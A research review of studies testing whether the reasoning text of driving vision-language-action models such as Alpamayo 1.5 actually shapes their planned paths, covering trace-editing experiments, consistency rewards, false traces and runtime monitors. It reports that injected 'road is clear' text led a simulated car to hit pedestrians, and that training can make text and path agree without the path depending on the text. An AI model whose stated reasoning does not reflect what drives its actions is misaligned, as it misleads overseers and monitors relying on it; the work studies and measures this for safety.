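DriveMA's agreement score, and probably Alpamayo's, is computed with the same rule as the training reward. If the rule wrongly accepts some mismatches between text and trajectory, the score counts them as successes, and training may have made them more common. Testing on new scenes shows whether the model still satisfies the rule, but it doesn't reveal the rule's mistakes.

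A different rule or human graders could find those mistakes and give a better estimate of agreement, but they still couldn't distinguish the text-guided planner from the image-guided one.

Training planners for agreement also makes agreement weaker evidence that the text guides the trajectory, even if the agreement score is perfectly accurate. Suppose half of all planners are text-guided and half are image-guided. Before consistency training, 90% of the text-guided planners and 30% of the image-guided ones score high on agreement. A planner with a high score then has a 75% chance of being text-guided (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). Now suppose that training raises agreement without changing how any planner chooses its path, so that 98% of the text-guided planners and 95% of the image-guided ones score high. A planner with a high score now has only a 51% chance of being text-guided, barely above the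 initial 50%.

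## Tests that change the text and watch the trajectory

To find out whether the text guides the path, researchers have to give the planner a trace it did not generate. As in the earlier example, they keep the images fixed, replace "nudge left" with "stop behind the parked car" and run the planner again. A program then measures how far the second path lies from the first. With Alpamayo, researchers also have to reuse the decoder's random starting noise, because new noise could change the path even if the text had no influence.

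Any change of wording may disturb a network a little, whatever the words mean. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_edited, a_own) − D(a_paraphrased, a_own)

D is the average displacement between two paths from the same model. If the new trace moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase of the old one moves it by 0.3 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres.

### What each result can show

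If the path moves, it depends on something in the text, at least in that scene. It may depend on the meaning or on something else, such as the text's length or an unusual word. D cannot distinguish these cases because it measures distance without direction. The test can show that the meaning matters only if the path moves the way the new text describes.

If the path doesn't change, the images outweighed the edited sentence in that scene. This can be good driving, since a planner that obeyed "Nudge left" with a lorry coming the other way would crash. An unchanged path is therefore most informative in scenes where the images allow more than one manoeuvre.

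The replacement text can also distort the result. The planner is trained on traces that mostly fit the images, so it doesn't learn how to respond to "Stop for the pedestrian" on an empty road. It might ignore that sentence even though it normally uses its traces, or it might swerve because the combination is unfamiliar. The safest replacements are other traces that the model sometimes produces for the same scene, such as one about passing the parked car and one about waiting for it.

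### One scene in which the text changed nothing

*CausalDriveBench* concludes that driving models reason alongside their planning, not before it, based largely on a test in a single scene. In that scene, a car is accelerating straight through a green light at an open junction. The researchers replaced each model's trace with five others, which described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a light that had turned red, accelerating through, turning left and turning right. A planner that followed its text should have produced five clearly different paths.

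The researchers tested two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models. They also hid the images, the car's past motion or both, to see whether the text would then determine the trajectory.

| Inputs left besides the trace | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
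| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | No effect | Some effect | Meaningless paths | Meaningless paths |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect | Meaningless paths | Meaningless paths |

OpenREAD's paths spread out only after the researchers hid the images, while Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together even when the trace was the model's only remaining description of the scene.

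In a second part of the test, the researchers removed the trace. With images and past motion still available, Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly changed, OpenREAD's changed somewhat, and the two general-purpose models produced meaningless paths.

These verdicts are qualitative because the researchers plotted the paths and described their spread without giving distances. They also don't report checking that the replacement text reached the part of Alpamayo that plans the path. If it hadn't, every row would have shown the same "no effect". This is only a possibility, but the bottom row makes it worth ruling out.

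A larger experiment in the same paper also suggests that text can affect Alpamayo's path. The researchers gave the model 1,000 prompts that described a change to the scene, such as a different traffic light, and asked for a new path. The path stayed essentially the same in 34% of cases and moved appropriately in 16.8%. *CausalDriveBench* treats these prompts as entering the model through the same channel as the trace. If text entering that way had no effect, far more than 34% of the paths should have stayed the same. However, some of the movement may come from the format of the questions, many of which asked for a shorter path.

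The paper's analysis of the model's layers does not resolve this. It compares Alpamayo 1.5 with Cosmos-Reason2, which it treats as the parent model, while both process the benchmark's questions. On three of the four question levels, the activations in Alpamayo's last ten layers varied along the equivalent of only 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions, against 43 to 58 in the parent. Those layers also barely changed the model's prediction of the next word. But the analysis did not edit any traces, and the decoder also reads cached information from earlier layers, so the trace could still influence the path through those earlier layers.

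### Edits that moved the path

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited the traces of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. They used two empty roads so that no obstacle could also affect the trajectory. For Alpamayo, they replaced the trace with one of three sentences, such as "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane."

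They first removed each model's own trace and reinserted it unchanged, using the same editing procedure. Alpamayo's path stayed the same, so any later change came from the new words and not from the editing software.

The table shows the change, in metres, in how far the car would travel in the next two seconds. The Alpamayo-R1 figures come from a separate set of runs.

| Replacement trace | Alpamayo 1.5, city road | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban road | Alpamayo-R1 |
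|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.051 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −0.043 |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −0.066 |

Every path moved in the direction the text indicated, which is better evidence than distance alone that the text's meaning affected the path. But the movement was small. A steady deceleration of about 0.2 m/s² would produce the same shortfall of 0.39 metres over two seconds. A car stopping for an obstacle might brake ten times as hard. DriveMA's rules would still label this path "keep", because the threshold for a slowdown is 0.448 m/s².

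The effect grew when the simulated car followed its altered plans. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a stationary car, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. Each new plan starts from the speed the previous one produced, and the past positions fed to the model reflect the earlier slowing, so small reductions can build up.

Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles in the road and kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 in text that the road was clear. Without this text, the car stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, and the model still stopped. The text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak. CARLA's simulated images probably weaken that evidence further, since Alpamayo learned from real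 camera images. The researchers treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

ORION's planned path changes with its text but does not depend on what the text means, so a changed path is not enough to show that a model acts on its reasoning. Text about pedestrians, animals and red lights made ORION's paths longer rather than shorter. One trace that ORION wrote did shorten the path on the city road, by an average of 0.43 metres at three seconds, but the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times shortened it by 3.7 metres. Yet in ordinary driving, ORION's stated and planned changes of speed agreed more consistently than Alpamayo's, so even in a released model, text and path can agree without the path depending on the text's meaning.

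### The same test on recorded drives

Manalu and colleagues ran a broader test on 349 recorded driving events in the format that Alpamayo expects. They edited the text in five ways. Two edits removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with dots. The other three changed the decision, by rewriting it with a language model, negating it with a template, or using a program to insert a decision from another scene. They tested ORION on DriveLM, a different set of 799 scenes.

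The table gives Δ in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
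| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when their text was removed than when it gave a different decision. For Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the trace moved the path no more than a paraphrase did, while each of the three changes of decision moved it by about half a metre. This suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 usually plans the same path from the images alone, but that a contradictory trace can change it. A test that only removes the text would miss this influence.

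Half a metre is still much less than the path would move if the planner fully followed the new text. In the parked-car example, switching from a nudge left to an equal nudge right would move the path by about 1.6 metres on this measure, and switching from passing to waiting would move it by about 14 metres. The averages don't show whether the planner follows new text a little in every scene, or follows it fully in a few scenes and ignores it in the rest. Monitoring the planner would require knowing which is true.

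Manalu and colleagues also report only how far the paths moved after each edit, not whether a path moved right when the text changed to "nudge right". Their earlier finding that Alpamayo 1.5's paths ended on the stated side less than half the time is a reason not to assume that the edited paths moved as the text said, although that endpoint check is unreliable for small nudges.

### Turning the trace up and down

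In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) changed how strongly the existing reasoning trace steers Alpamayo 1.5, rather than editing the trace to replace one instruction with another. They cite the CARLA study as evidence that editing a trace changes the path.

Alpamayo 1.5's decoder takes ten refinement steps. At each step k, it calculates a velocity v, the direction in which to adjust the unfinished path. Seo and Joa calculate this twice, once with the trace in the model's cache and once with only the trace removed, and combine the results:

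x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · (v_without + w · [v_with − v_without])

Here x_k is the unfinished path and Δt is the step size. A weight w of 1 gives the original model, and 0 removes the trace. Suppose the leftward component of the adjustment is 0.2 without the trace and 0.6 with it. A weight of 0.5 gives 0.4, and a weight of 2 gives 1.0, which is further left than the original model's 0.6.

The researchers kept the model frozen and tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and on Waymo's recorded scenes. They also trained a small controller to choose a weight at each step. In the table, "path cost" is a scaled distance from the recorded drive, measured over 358 AlpaSim scenes, so lower is better. The next two columns come from 300 scenes in which the model drove the simulated car, and the last column is the rater feedback score on 358 Waymo frames.

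| Weight on the trace | Path cost | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions | Waymo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.132 | 243 | 21 | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 1.050 | 254 | 10 | 8.210 |
| 1 | 1.170 | 252 | 13 | 8.236 |
| 2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 7.973 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.977 | 262 | 7 | 8.303 |

Removing the trace brought the planned paths slightly closer to the recorded drives, but the model passed fewer scenes when it drove. Each scene was run only once, so the difference between 243 and 252 could be chance. On Waymo, weights of 0.75 and 1 gave almost the same score, and amplifying the trace made driving steadily worse. The controller did best throughout, although the researchers picked the version in the Waymo column because it scored highest on the same frames. On Waymo's hidden test set, the controller scored 8.135, against 8.079 for the largest DriveMA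 model.

These results confirm that the trace affects the decoder, since otherwise the two velocities would be equal and changing the weight would have no effect. They are weaker evidence that the decoder uses the trace's meaning. Averaging two imperfect predictions often reduces error, so the lower path cost at 0.5 might come partly from the blending itself. Mixing the trace with a paraphrase of it would test this. Seo and Joa also report the quality of the paths but not how far each one moved.

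Another way to test the text's influence is to improve it, which has the advantage that the model still writes its own sentences. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a small value model that predicts from a partly written trace whether the finished trace will be correct, and uses that prediction to steer the writing. On a frozen Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Collisions fell by 30.4% on a set of difficult AlpaSim scenes.

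The unsteered model's performance determined which scenes were included, so any second attempt would probably bring some improvement. However, the method also beat choosing the best of four outputs with the same amount of compute. The planner didn't change, so the extra gain probably came through the text. In DeepThinkVLA, a model for handling objects, the same approach raised the accuracy of statements about which action to take from 68.8% to 85.9%, but task success stayed about the same.

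### Why the findings clash

The studies disagree most about Alpamayo 1.5. *CausalDriveBench* found no influence of the text on the trajectory, Nguyen and colleagues call the influence strong, and Manalu and colleagues call it weak. The last two differ mostly in wording. A 0.6-metre change in the trajectory is large compared with the effect of a paraphrase and small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison, because the text should determine only the manoeuvre and leave the rest to the images.

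Much of the remaining conflict could come from how the researchers measured movement. At 10 metres per second, a three-second path is 30 metres long, and a difference of 0.4 metres would hardly be visible on a plot. A coarse measure hid the effect even within the CARLA study. The researchers sorted ordinary driving at 2 to 4 metres per second into accelerating, maintaining and slowing, and ignored changes below about 10%. Alpamayo 1.5's plan then counted as "maintain" in all but one of 2,125 cases, regardless of what was in the trace.

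The scenes differ too. When a car is already accelerating through a green light, its momentum and the visual evidence strongly favour going straight. On the empty CARLA roads, only the absence of an obstacle contradicts a sentence about braking. One green-light scene can't show how the model behaves across 349 events.

The decoder is a less likely explanation. Manalu et al., Nguyen et al. and Seo et al. all tested the separate decoder that plans the car's path. *CausalDriveBench* refers only to a "trajectory head", but this is probably the same decoder, because the released model normally uses that decoder to produce its path.

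None of this explains why *CausalDriveBench* found no response to the replacement text when the images and past motion were hidden, since visual evidence could not have outweighed the text there. Either the model behaves strangely without its usual inputs or the replacement text did not reach the decoder. Putting the model's own trace back, as in the CARLA study, would help show which. Until someone does that, the larger studies deserve more weight. They support the view that the text's meaning has a modest influence on Alpamayo 1.5's path, and that the influence varies with the scene.

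*CausalDriveBench* found that Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path without a trace, which agrees with the 0.005-metre change from deleting the trace in the recorded drives. *CausalDriveBench* conflicts with the other studies only in its finding about contradictory traces.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tests the same model before and after consistency training. The closest comparison is between Alpamayo-R1, which had only SFT, and Alpamayo 1.5, which also had reinforcement learning. Both teams that edited traces found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the edits. On recorded drives, Alpamayo-R1 reacted to rewritten decisions but hardly to negated decisions or decisions taken from other scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to all three.

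Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the difference. They describe the earlier model's effects as three to five times weaker, but the ratios in their figures range from 1.6 for acceleration to 8 for the pedestrian. They also note that Alpamayo 1.5 had more training data and a newer backbone, and either could make a planner respond more reliably to the meaning of a sentence. Manalu and colleagues overlook this when they write that the two models differ only in post-training.

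Other researchers have had some of what the right experiment requires. Foutter and colleagues had Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and five planners trained from one SFT model, but they report no test that swaps the models' traces. Zheng and colleagues replaced DriveMA's declarations, but only before reinforcement learning.

Even a clean comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning would combine the effect of the consistency reward with the effects of the rewards for the trace and the path. To isolate the consistency reward, developers would have to train two copies of one SFT model that differ only in whether they receive it. They could then give both copies the same replacement traces, each describing a manoeuvre the scene allows, and count how often the path carries out the new manoeuvre. If the path from the copy trained with the consistency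 reward matched that copy's own traces more often but followed the replacements no more often, the reward would have taught the model to produce matching traces and paths without making the path depend more on the trace.

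## Whether the text is true of the scene

A planner that follows a false trace can choose the wrong path. Seo and Joa show a simulated scene in which Alpamayo 1.5's trace describes a lane change that isn't possible on that road, and the planned path follows the trace and departs from the recorded drive. Because the text and the path agree, a consistency reward would not correct the error.

A trace can also be wrong in less obvious ways. In the parked-car example, it might name the car correctly but leave out a child about to run into the road. Or it might give a van in a nearby driveway as the reason for nudging left, when the van is there but doesn't affect the drive. Researchers have tested for each kind of error, though mostly in different models and with different checks.

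### How many traces are false

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tests Alpamayo-R1 on 100 recorded clips, with three outputs per clip, and reports an overall score of 42.5%. This score isn't the share of traces that were true, although Seo and Joa cite the paper when they write that fewer than half of a driving model's traces match the scene.

The score averages two others, which the researchers computed by searching the traces for keywords. One of them, 49.6%, measures whether the path carries out the manoeuvre in the text, which is agreement. Only the other, 35.3%, compares the text with the scene:

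F = |named ∩ present| / |named ∪ relevant|

Here "named" is the set of objects in the trace, "present" is the set of objects in the dataset's labels, and "relevant" is the set of labelled objects near the car. Suppose the trace names only the parked car, while the labels also include a pedestrian on the pavement and a car waiting in a side street. The trace scores 1/3, although every word is true. Alpamayo's traces are one or two sentences about what influenced the driving, so on a busy street even a perfect trace would usually get a low score.

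Mayumu and colleagues also report 94 missed pedestrians, in a third of the 282 outputs they could check. They treat a pedestrian as relevant if the person is within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side. Someone walking along the pavement behind the car would count as missed if the trace didn't mention them. The same person could be counted three times, once for each output from the same clip.

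The figure closest to a rate of false traces is much lower, at 8.9%. In 25 of the 282 outputs, the trace included something that wasn't in the labels. This could be an underestimate. The labels cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so the check can't detect an invented red light. It also accepts any vehicle ahead and within four metres to the side as a lead vehicle, so Yu and colleagues' example, in which the trace placed a vehicle from the next lane "directly ahead in our lane", could pass. The figure could also be an overestimate, because a program produced the labels and any real object it missed would make a true trace look false.

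Outputs with an overall score of at least 50% had an average displacement error of 1.69 metres, compared with 2.28 metres for the rest. Mayumu and colleagues conclude that the score predicts how good the path is. But crowded streets lower the score and are probably also harder to plan for, so the truth of the text may explain little of the difference.

The researchers also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. The trace changed in 226 of 265 usable outputs, which suggests the text is sensitive to image quality. However, the text also varied in 88 of the 100 clips between runs that differed only in random seed. Two different traces can both be true, as with passing the parked car and waiting behind it, so neither number is an error rate.

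The paper doesn't specify whether its model was trained with reinforcement learning. The model's name matches NVIDIA's first release, which apparently had only supervised fine-tuning, so the 8.9% figure probably describes a model without consistency training. For Alpamayo 1.5, *When Reasoning Helps Action* counted 75.9% of the unsteered traces as correct. The two studies used different scenes and tests, so comparing them can't show whether reinforcement learning made the traces more accurate.

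Foutter and colleagues had Gemini check their planner's scene descriptions against the camera image. In Germany, the share of descriptions with a false claim fell from 52% after SFT to 31% with the Pinocchio reward and 23% with the reference judge. In the United States, it fell from about 50% to 26% and 18%. Each description covers the whole street in two or three sentences, so it has more chances to be wrong than an Alpamayo trace.

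Both of those rewards use the camera image to grade the text. Neither path error nor Alpamayo's consistency rule does. After training on path error alone, 48% of the German descriptions contained a false claim.

### Better paths without better text

The comparison of Alpamayo 1.5 with its version from before reinforcement learning could have shown whether the traces became more truthful. Foutter and colleagues gave both models identical inputs from NVIDIA's public validation data, and an annotator's judgments of the traces sorted the 200 samples into six groups:

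- The trace changed and only the new one fitted the scene.
- The trace changed and only the old one fitted.
- The trace changed and both fitted.
- The trace changed and neither fitted.
- The trace stayed the same and fitted.
- The trace stayed the same and didn't fit.

For each group, the researchers counted how often the newer model's path was closer to the human driver's. Sideways error often improved without a better trace, including where both models gave the same trace and it didn't fit the scene. When the two traces were of similar quality, error along the road improved by about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. The older model did better only where the trace had changed and neither version fitted the scene.

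A more accurate path is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying text is true. The network can improve its driving while generating the same wrong explanation for it.

But the study is small, and the paper doesn't report whether the annotator knew which model produced each trace. It also describes only "an annotator", with no second person to check the judgments. The choice of annotator could matter, because in the same researchers' study of Gemini's labels, one of four people barely agreed with the others about whether descriptions fitted the image.

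A chart shows the size of each group only by the size of a dot. Six equal groups would have about 33 samples each, and if the groups are unequal, some have fewer. If the newer model won 20 of 33, its win rate would be 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 77%, so the result could easily be chance. A path that is a centimetre closer also counts as much toward the win rate as one that is five metres closer.

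The paper doesn't report how many traces fitted the scene before and after reinforcement learning, a more useful result that could be counted from the annotator's marks. The study therefore shows that paths can improve without better text, but not whether the text improved overall.

### Painting a danger into the picture

Changing the scene is another way to test whether the text describes it. Foutter and colleagues took 66 of their German test scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to the forward camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. The rest of the image stayed the same, and the hazard had to be one that could plausibly have appeared after the preceding two seconds.

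Gemini then compared each planner's outputs for the original and altered images. It received both images, both sets of text and plots of both paths, but not the name of the hazard. It gave separate scores from 0 to 2 for the text, for the path and for how well the two responded together. To score 2, the text had to identify the hazard and state a sensible reaction, and the path had to show braking, steering away or another reaction in a suitable direction. Only a score of 2 counted as a success.

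The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes better than 66, perhaps because Gemini marked one scene as unclear.

| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Responded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Trained on path error only | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Reference judge | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
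| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues report that their planner, Pinocchio, responded 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest of the other planners on the combined measure. The counts were five scenes and three. If the two planners were equally likely to succeed, Pinocchio would get at least five of the eight successes by chance more than a third of the time. The result is compatible with a real benefit but is very weak evidence for one.

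The text scores are even closer. Pinocchio's planner correctly identified the hazard and stated a reaction in 12 scenes, and the planner trained only on path error did so in 11. The reference judge's planner described ordinary streets most accurately but succeeded least often here. With so few scenes, this could also be chance, but it's a reason not to assume that a planner that describes ordinary traffic accurately will also report a rare danger.

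The table also allows a rough check of whether text and path responded to the same thing. If they were independent in Pinocchio's planner, we would expect both to succeed in about 3.8 scenes (12 × 21 / 66). Gemini counted five. For the planner trained on path error, the expected number is 2.7 and the actual one is three. The combined score isn't exactly a count of scenes where both succeeded, and these numbers are too small to rule out a link. But in at least seven of the 12 scenes where Pinocchio's planner described the danger well, its output as a whole fell short.

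Foutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cyclist painted into the scene. The planner trained on path error generated text saying it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would yield, but steered without braking. In another scene, with a person in a high-visibility vest beside a delivery truck, Alpamayo's trace described nudging left for the truck.

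A text that mentioned the hazard vaguely or put it in the wrong place scored 1, which counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that the planners missed more than 80% of the dangers. Alpamayo may also have been at a disadvantage. It normally receives four frames from each of four cameras, and the paper describes changing only the forward image. If the other images stayed as they were, Alpamayo had conflicting evidence about whether the hazard existed.

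None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, and the researchers treat the scores as a rough indication rather than a measure of driving skill. They used human scores on a separate set of images to refine Gemini's instructions, but they don't report how often Gemini and people agreed. Gemini made the hazards, graded the responses, and had labelled the data used to train Pinocchio.

### Objects that matter and objects that don't

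A trace can name a real object and still get the cause wrong. *CausalDriveBench* tests this with 7,285 questions about recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. It sorts the visible objects in each scene into three kinds, according to their effect on the car:

- An active object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading would be different.
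- A dormant object has no effect now, but could gain one through a single change that is physically possible within half a second.
- A distractor is visible but meets neither condition.

Suppose the car has started to steer around a parked car. The parked car is active, because without it the car would be going straight. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is dormant, since they could step into the road and make the car brake. The van in the driveway is a distractor.

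Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene, and people reviewed every one. They corrected 46% of the graphs, mostly by changing an object's status, and often because Claude had listed a distractor as a cause. A later check of 365 finished questions found errors in three (0.82%).

The questions cover, for example, which objects are influencing the car and whether it would behave differently if one of them disappeared. About 83% are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options, so random guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Cosmos-Reason2, which the researchers treat as Alpamayo's base model, scored 70.6%, the highest of the 13 models.

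The table compares Alpamayo with three other driving models for which the researchers had a matching base model. The last column gives the rewards they list for reinforcement learning.

| Driving model | Score | Base model's score | Change in points | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 70.6% | −33.7 | Trace quality, consistency, path quality |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 66.0% | −11.2 | None listed |
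| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 62.9% | −8.7 | Simulator's driving score |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 66.0% | −2.3 | Correct answers to driving questions, path error |

Driving models tended to treat irrelevant objects as causes. On average, the ten driving models in the benchmark scored 6.8 points higher on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, while the three general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower on active objects than on distractors. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 46.4% of the questions about active objects correctly and 32.7% of those about distractors.

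These scores don't measure what share of Alpamayo's traces name a false cause, because the benchmark's questions are in a format that Alpamayo doesn't use when it drives. Training could make a model worse at answering them without making its ordinary traces less true.

### Did the consistency reward cause the low score?

*CausalDriveBench* names the consistency reward as a "probable cause" of Alpamayo's large loss. It argues that the reward ties the model's reasoning to paths common in its training data, so a correct explanation of an unusual situation loses reward because it doesn't fit a typical path. OpenREAD's main language reward, by contrast, depends on whether an answer is right, whatever path the model plans. RecogDrive's reinforcement learning changed only the planner and left the language model frozen, so *CausalDriveBench* attributes its loss to earlier supervised training.

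The order of the three losses fits this hypothesis, but three models aren't enough to establish it. Besides their rewards, the models differ in their base models, training data and architecture, any of which could produce the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't retrain any model with a different reward and that their explanation is an interpretation.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. NVIDIA's published rule compares a trace with the path from the same rollout, not with typical paths, so a model that described an unusual manoeuvre and then carried it out would earn the full reward if the rule recognized the manoeuvre. The trace grade and the distance from the human driver's path are more likely to favour familiar behaviour, because both compare the model's output with a recorded drive. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that it used this rule to train Alpamayo 1.5.

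NVIDIA's own reward experiment provides some evidence against the hypothesis. Adding the consistency reward to the reasoning reward left the reasoning grade at 4.5 out of 5, and that grade covers the causes in the trace as well as the manoeuvre. The grade was also a training reward, and the experiment used ordinary driving traces from a much smaller model, so it can't rule out harm to other kinds of reasoning. But it is the only published test that adds the consistency reward to Alpamayo's training and grades the causes in the text.

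Starting from the same base model, UniDrive-VLA lost 11.2 points and OpenREAD lost 2.3. *CausalDriveBench* attributes this difference entirely to the two models' reinforcement learning rewards in its main text, but its appendix lists only Alpamayo 1.5, RecogDrive and OpenREAD as having had reinforcement learning. If the appendix is right, UniDrive-VLA's loss came from other driving training, and the same could be true of much of Alpamayo's loss.

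The driving models are also only loosely matched to their base models. RecogDrive started from InternVL3, but the researchers compared it with InternVL3.5. They list Alpamayo's base as Cosmos-Reason, without a version number, and compare it with Cosmos-Reason2. So part of each gap may come from version differences.

Alpamayo scored about nine points lower than random guessing would. To score that low, a model has to favour wrong answers systematically or give answers that the scoring program can't read. The program looks for "Yes", "No" or a letter and counts anything else as wrong. The researchers attribute ORION's 0% on the four-option questions to unreadable answers rather than bad reasoning, but they don't report how many of Alpamayo's answers were unreadable.

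If a fifth of Alpamayo's answers were unreadable, its accuracy on the rest would be about 46%, the level of guessing. Unreadable answers would have to make up almost half of the total to explain the whole gap between Alpamayo and the base model.

Tending to give the same answer could also lower a model's score. One type of question asks whether two road users influence each other, when they only seem connected because both affect the same junction. The correct answer is often "No", and Alpamayo got 66.4% right. It got only 16.7% right on yes-or-no questions about whether a distractor is irrelevant. The researchers believe that several weak models did well on the first type because they tended to answer "No".

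Formatting and answering habits probably don't explain the whole gap between Alpamayo and its base model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o graded the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2, Alpamayo averaged 0.71 and the base model 1.19. Alpamayo was worse at locating objects, explaining how they affect the car and recognizing when they would. The largest drop, from 1.65 to 0.81, was in whether the reasoning supported the final answer. So Alpamayo's consistency training, whatever form it took, did not make the model's reasoning consistent with its answers to questions.

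Alpamayo doesn't stand out in the benchmark's results on distractors either. After driving training, scores on active objects rose relative to scores on distractors by about 26 points for OpenREAD, 24 for RecogDrive and 17 for Alpamayo. If the consistency reward were the main reason that models mistake distractors for causes, Alpamayo should have the largest shift, but it has the smallest. Alpamayo's scores are so low that this comparison is uncertain, but the same tendency clearly appears in models trained without a consistency reward.

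A useful next test would require no training. NVIDIA has released the weights of Alpamayo-R1, which apparently had only SFT, so other researchers could ask it the same questions and count the unreadable answers separately. If it also scored below chance, the consistency reward would be an unlikely cause. If it scored close to its own base model, the later training would be a more likely cause, although Alpamayo 1.5's newer backbone and its other rewards could also be responsible.

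## What a runtime monitor can learn from a trained trace

The traces a runtime monitor reads are sometimes false, and the vehicle's paths only partly depend on them. To find out what a monitor can still catch, Yu and colleagues collected 150 outputs from the released Alpamayo 1.5 model as it drove in AlpaSim. They favoured varied scenes, so the rates below don't describe ordinary driving.

### Which traces a monitor can use

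A false or dangerous trace is a poor standard for judging a path. Yu and colleagues therefore accept a trace as a specification only if it is reliable:

Reliable(z, o) = G(z, o) ∧ S(m(z), o) ∧ L(z, o)

Here z is the trace, o is what the model observed, m(z) is the manoeuvre the trace proposes, and ∧ means "and". G requires every fact given as a reason to be true and visible. S requires the proposed manoeuvre to be safe in the actual scene. L requires the reasons to support the manoeuvre. For example, a trace fails L if it proposes yielding to a merging car by moving into that car's lane.

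Annotators judged the traces without looking at the trajectories, and 100 of the 150 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were illogical (6 traces had two of these faults). Traces about routine driving were reliable most often, at 61 of 75 for lane keeping and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. Only 16 of 42 traces about changing lanes were reliable, and 3 of 8 about yielding.

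### How the monitor compares text and path

For a reliable trace, the monitor computes

verdict = M(z, φ(a, ξ))

The function φ turns the trajectory a and any extra context ξ, such as a map, into evidence that M can compare with the trace. If the path contradicts the stated manoeuvre, omits it or departs from it substantially, the verdict is "inconsistent" and the monitor raises an alarm.

Yu and colleagues built three monitors that differ mainly in this evidence. The rule-based monitor is their reconstruction of Alpamayo-R1's consistency check. It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the trace into meta-actions, and requires the path to contain the same meta-actions in the same order. The ego-frame monitor gives a language model the trace and the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. The model scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

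The lane-aware monitor adds the path's distance from the centre of its lane. To find the lane, a program takes the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one with the smallest

Σₖ eₖ²

where eₖ is the sideways distance between waypoint k and the route. In one scene, the trace described nudging left for a trash bin on a road that bent to the right. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor raised a false alarm. Relative to the lane, the path had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, and the lane-aware monitor accepted it.

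Picking the route that best fits the path can make the path look well centred even when the car takes the wrong branch at a junction. The monitor has to detect this error from the change of heading, which it also receives.

People judged that 26 of the 100 paths with reliable traces didn't match. The table shows how many of these mismatches each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matches) | Median time per check |
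|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

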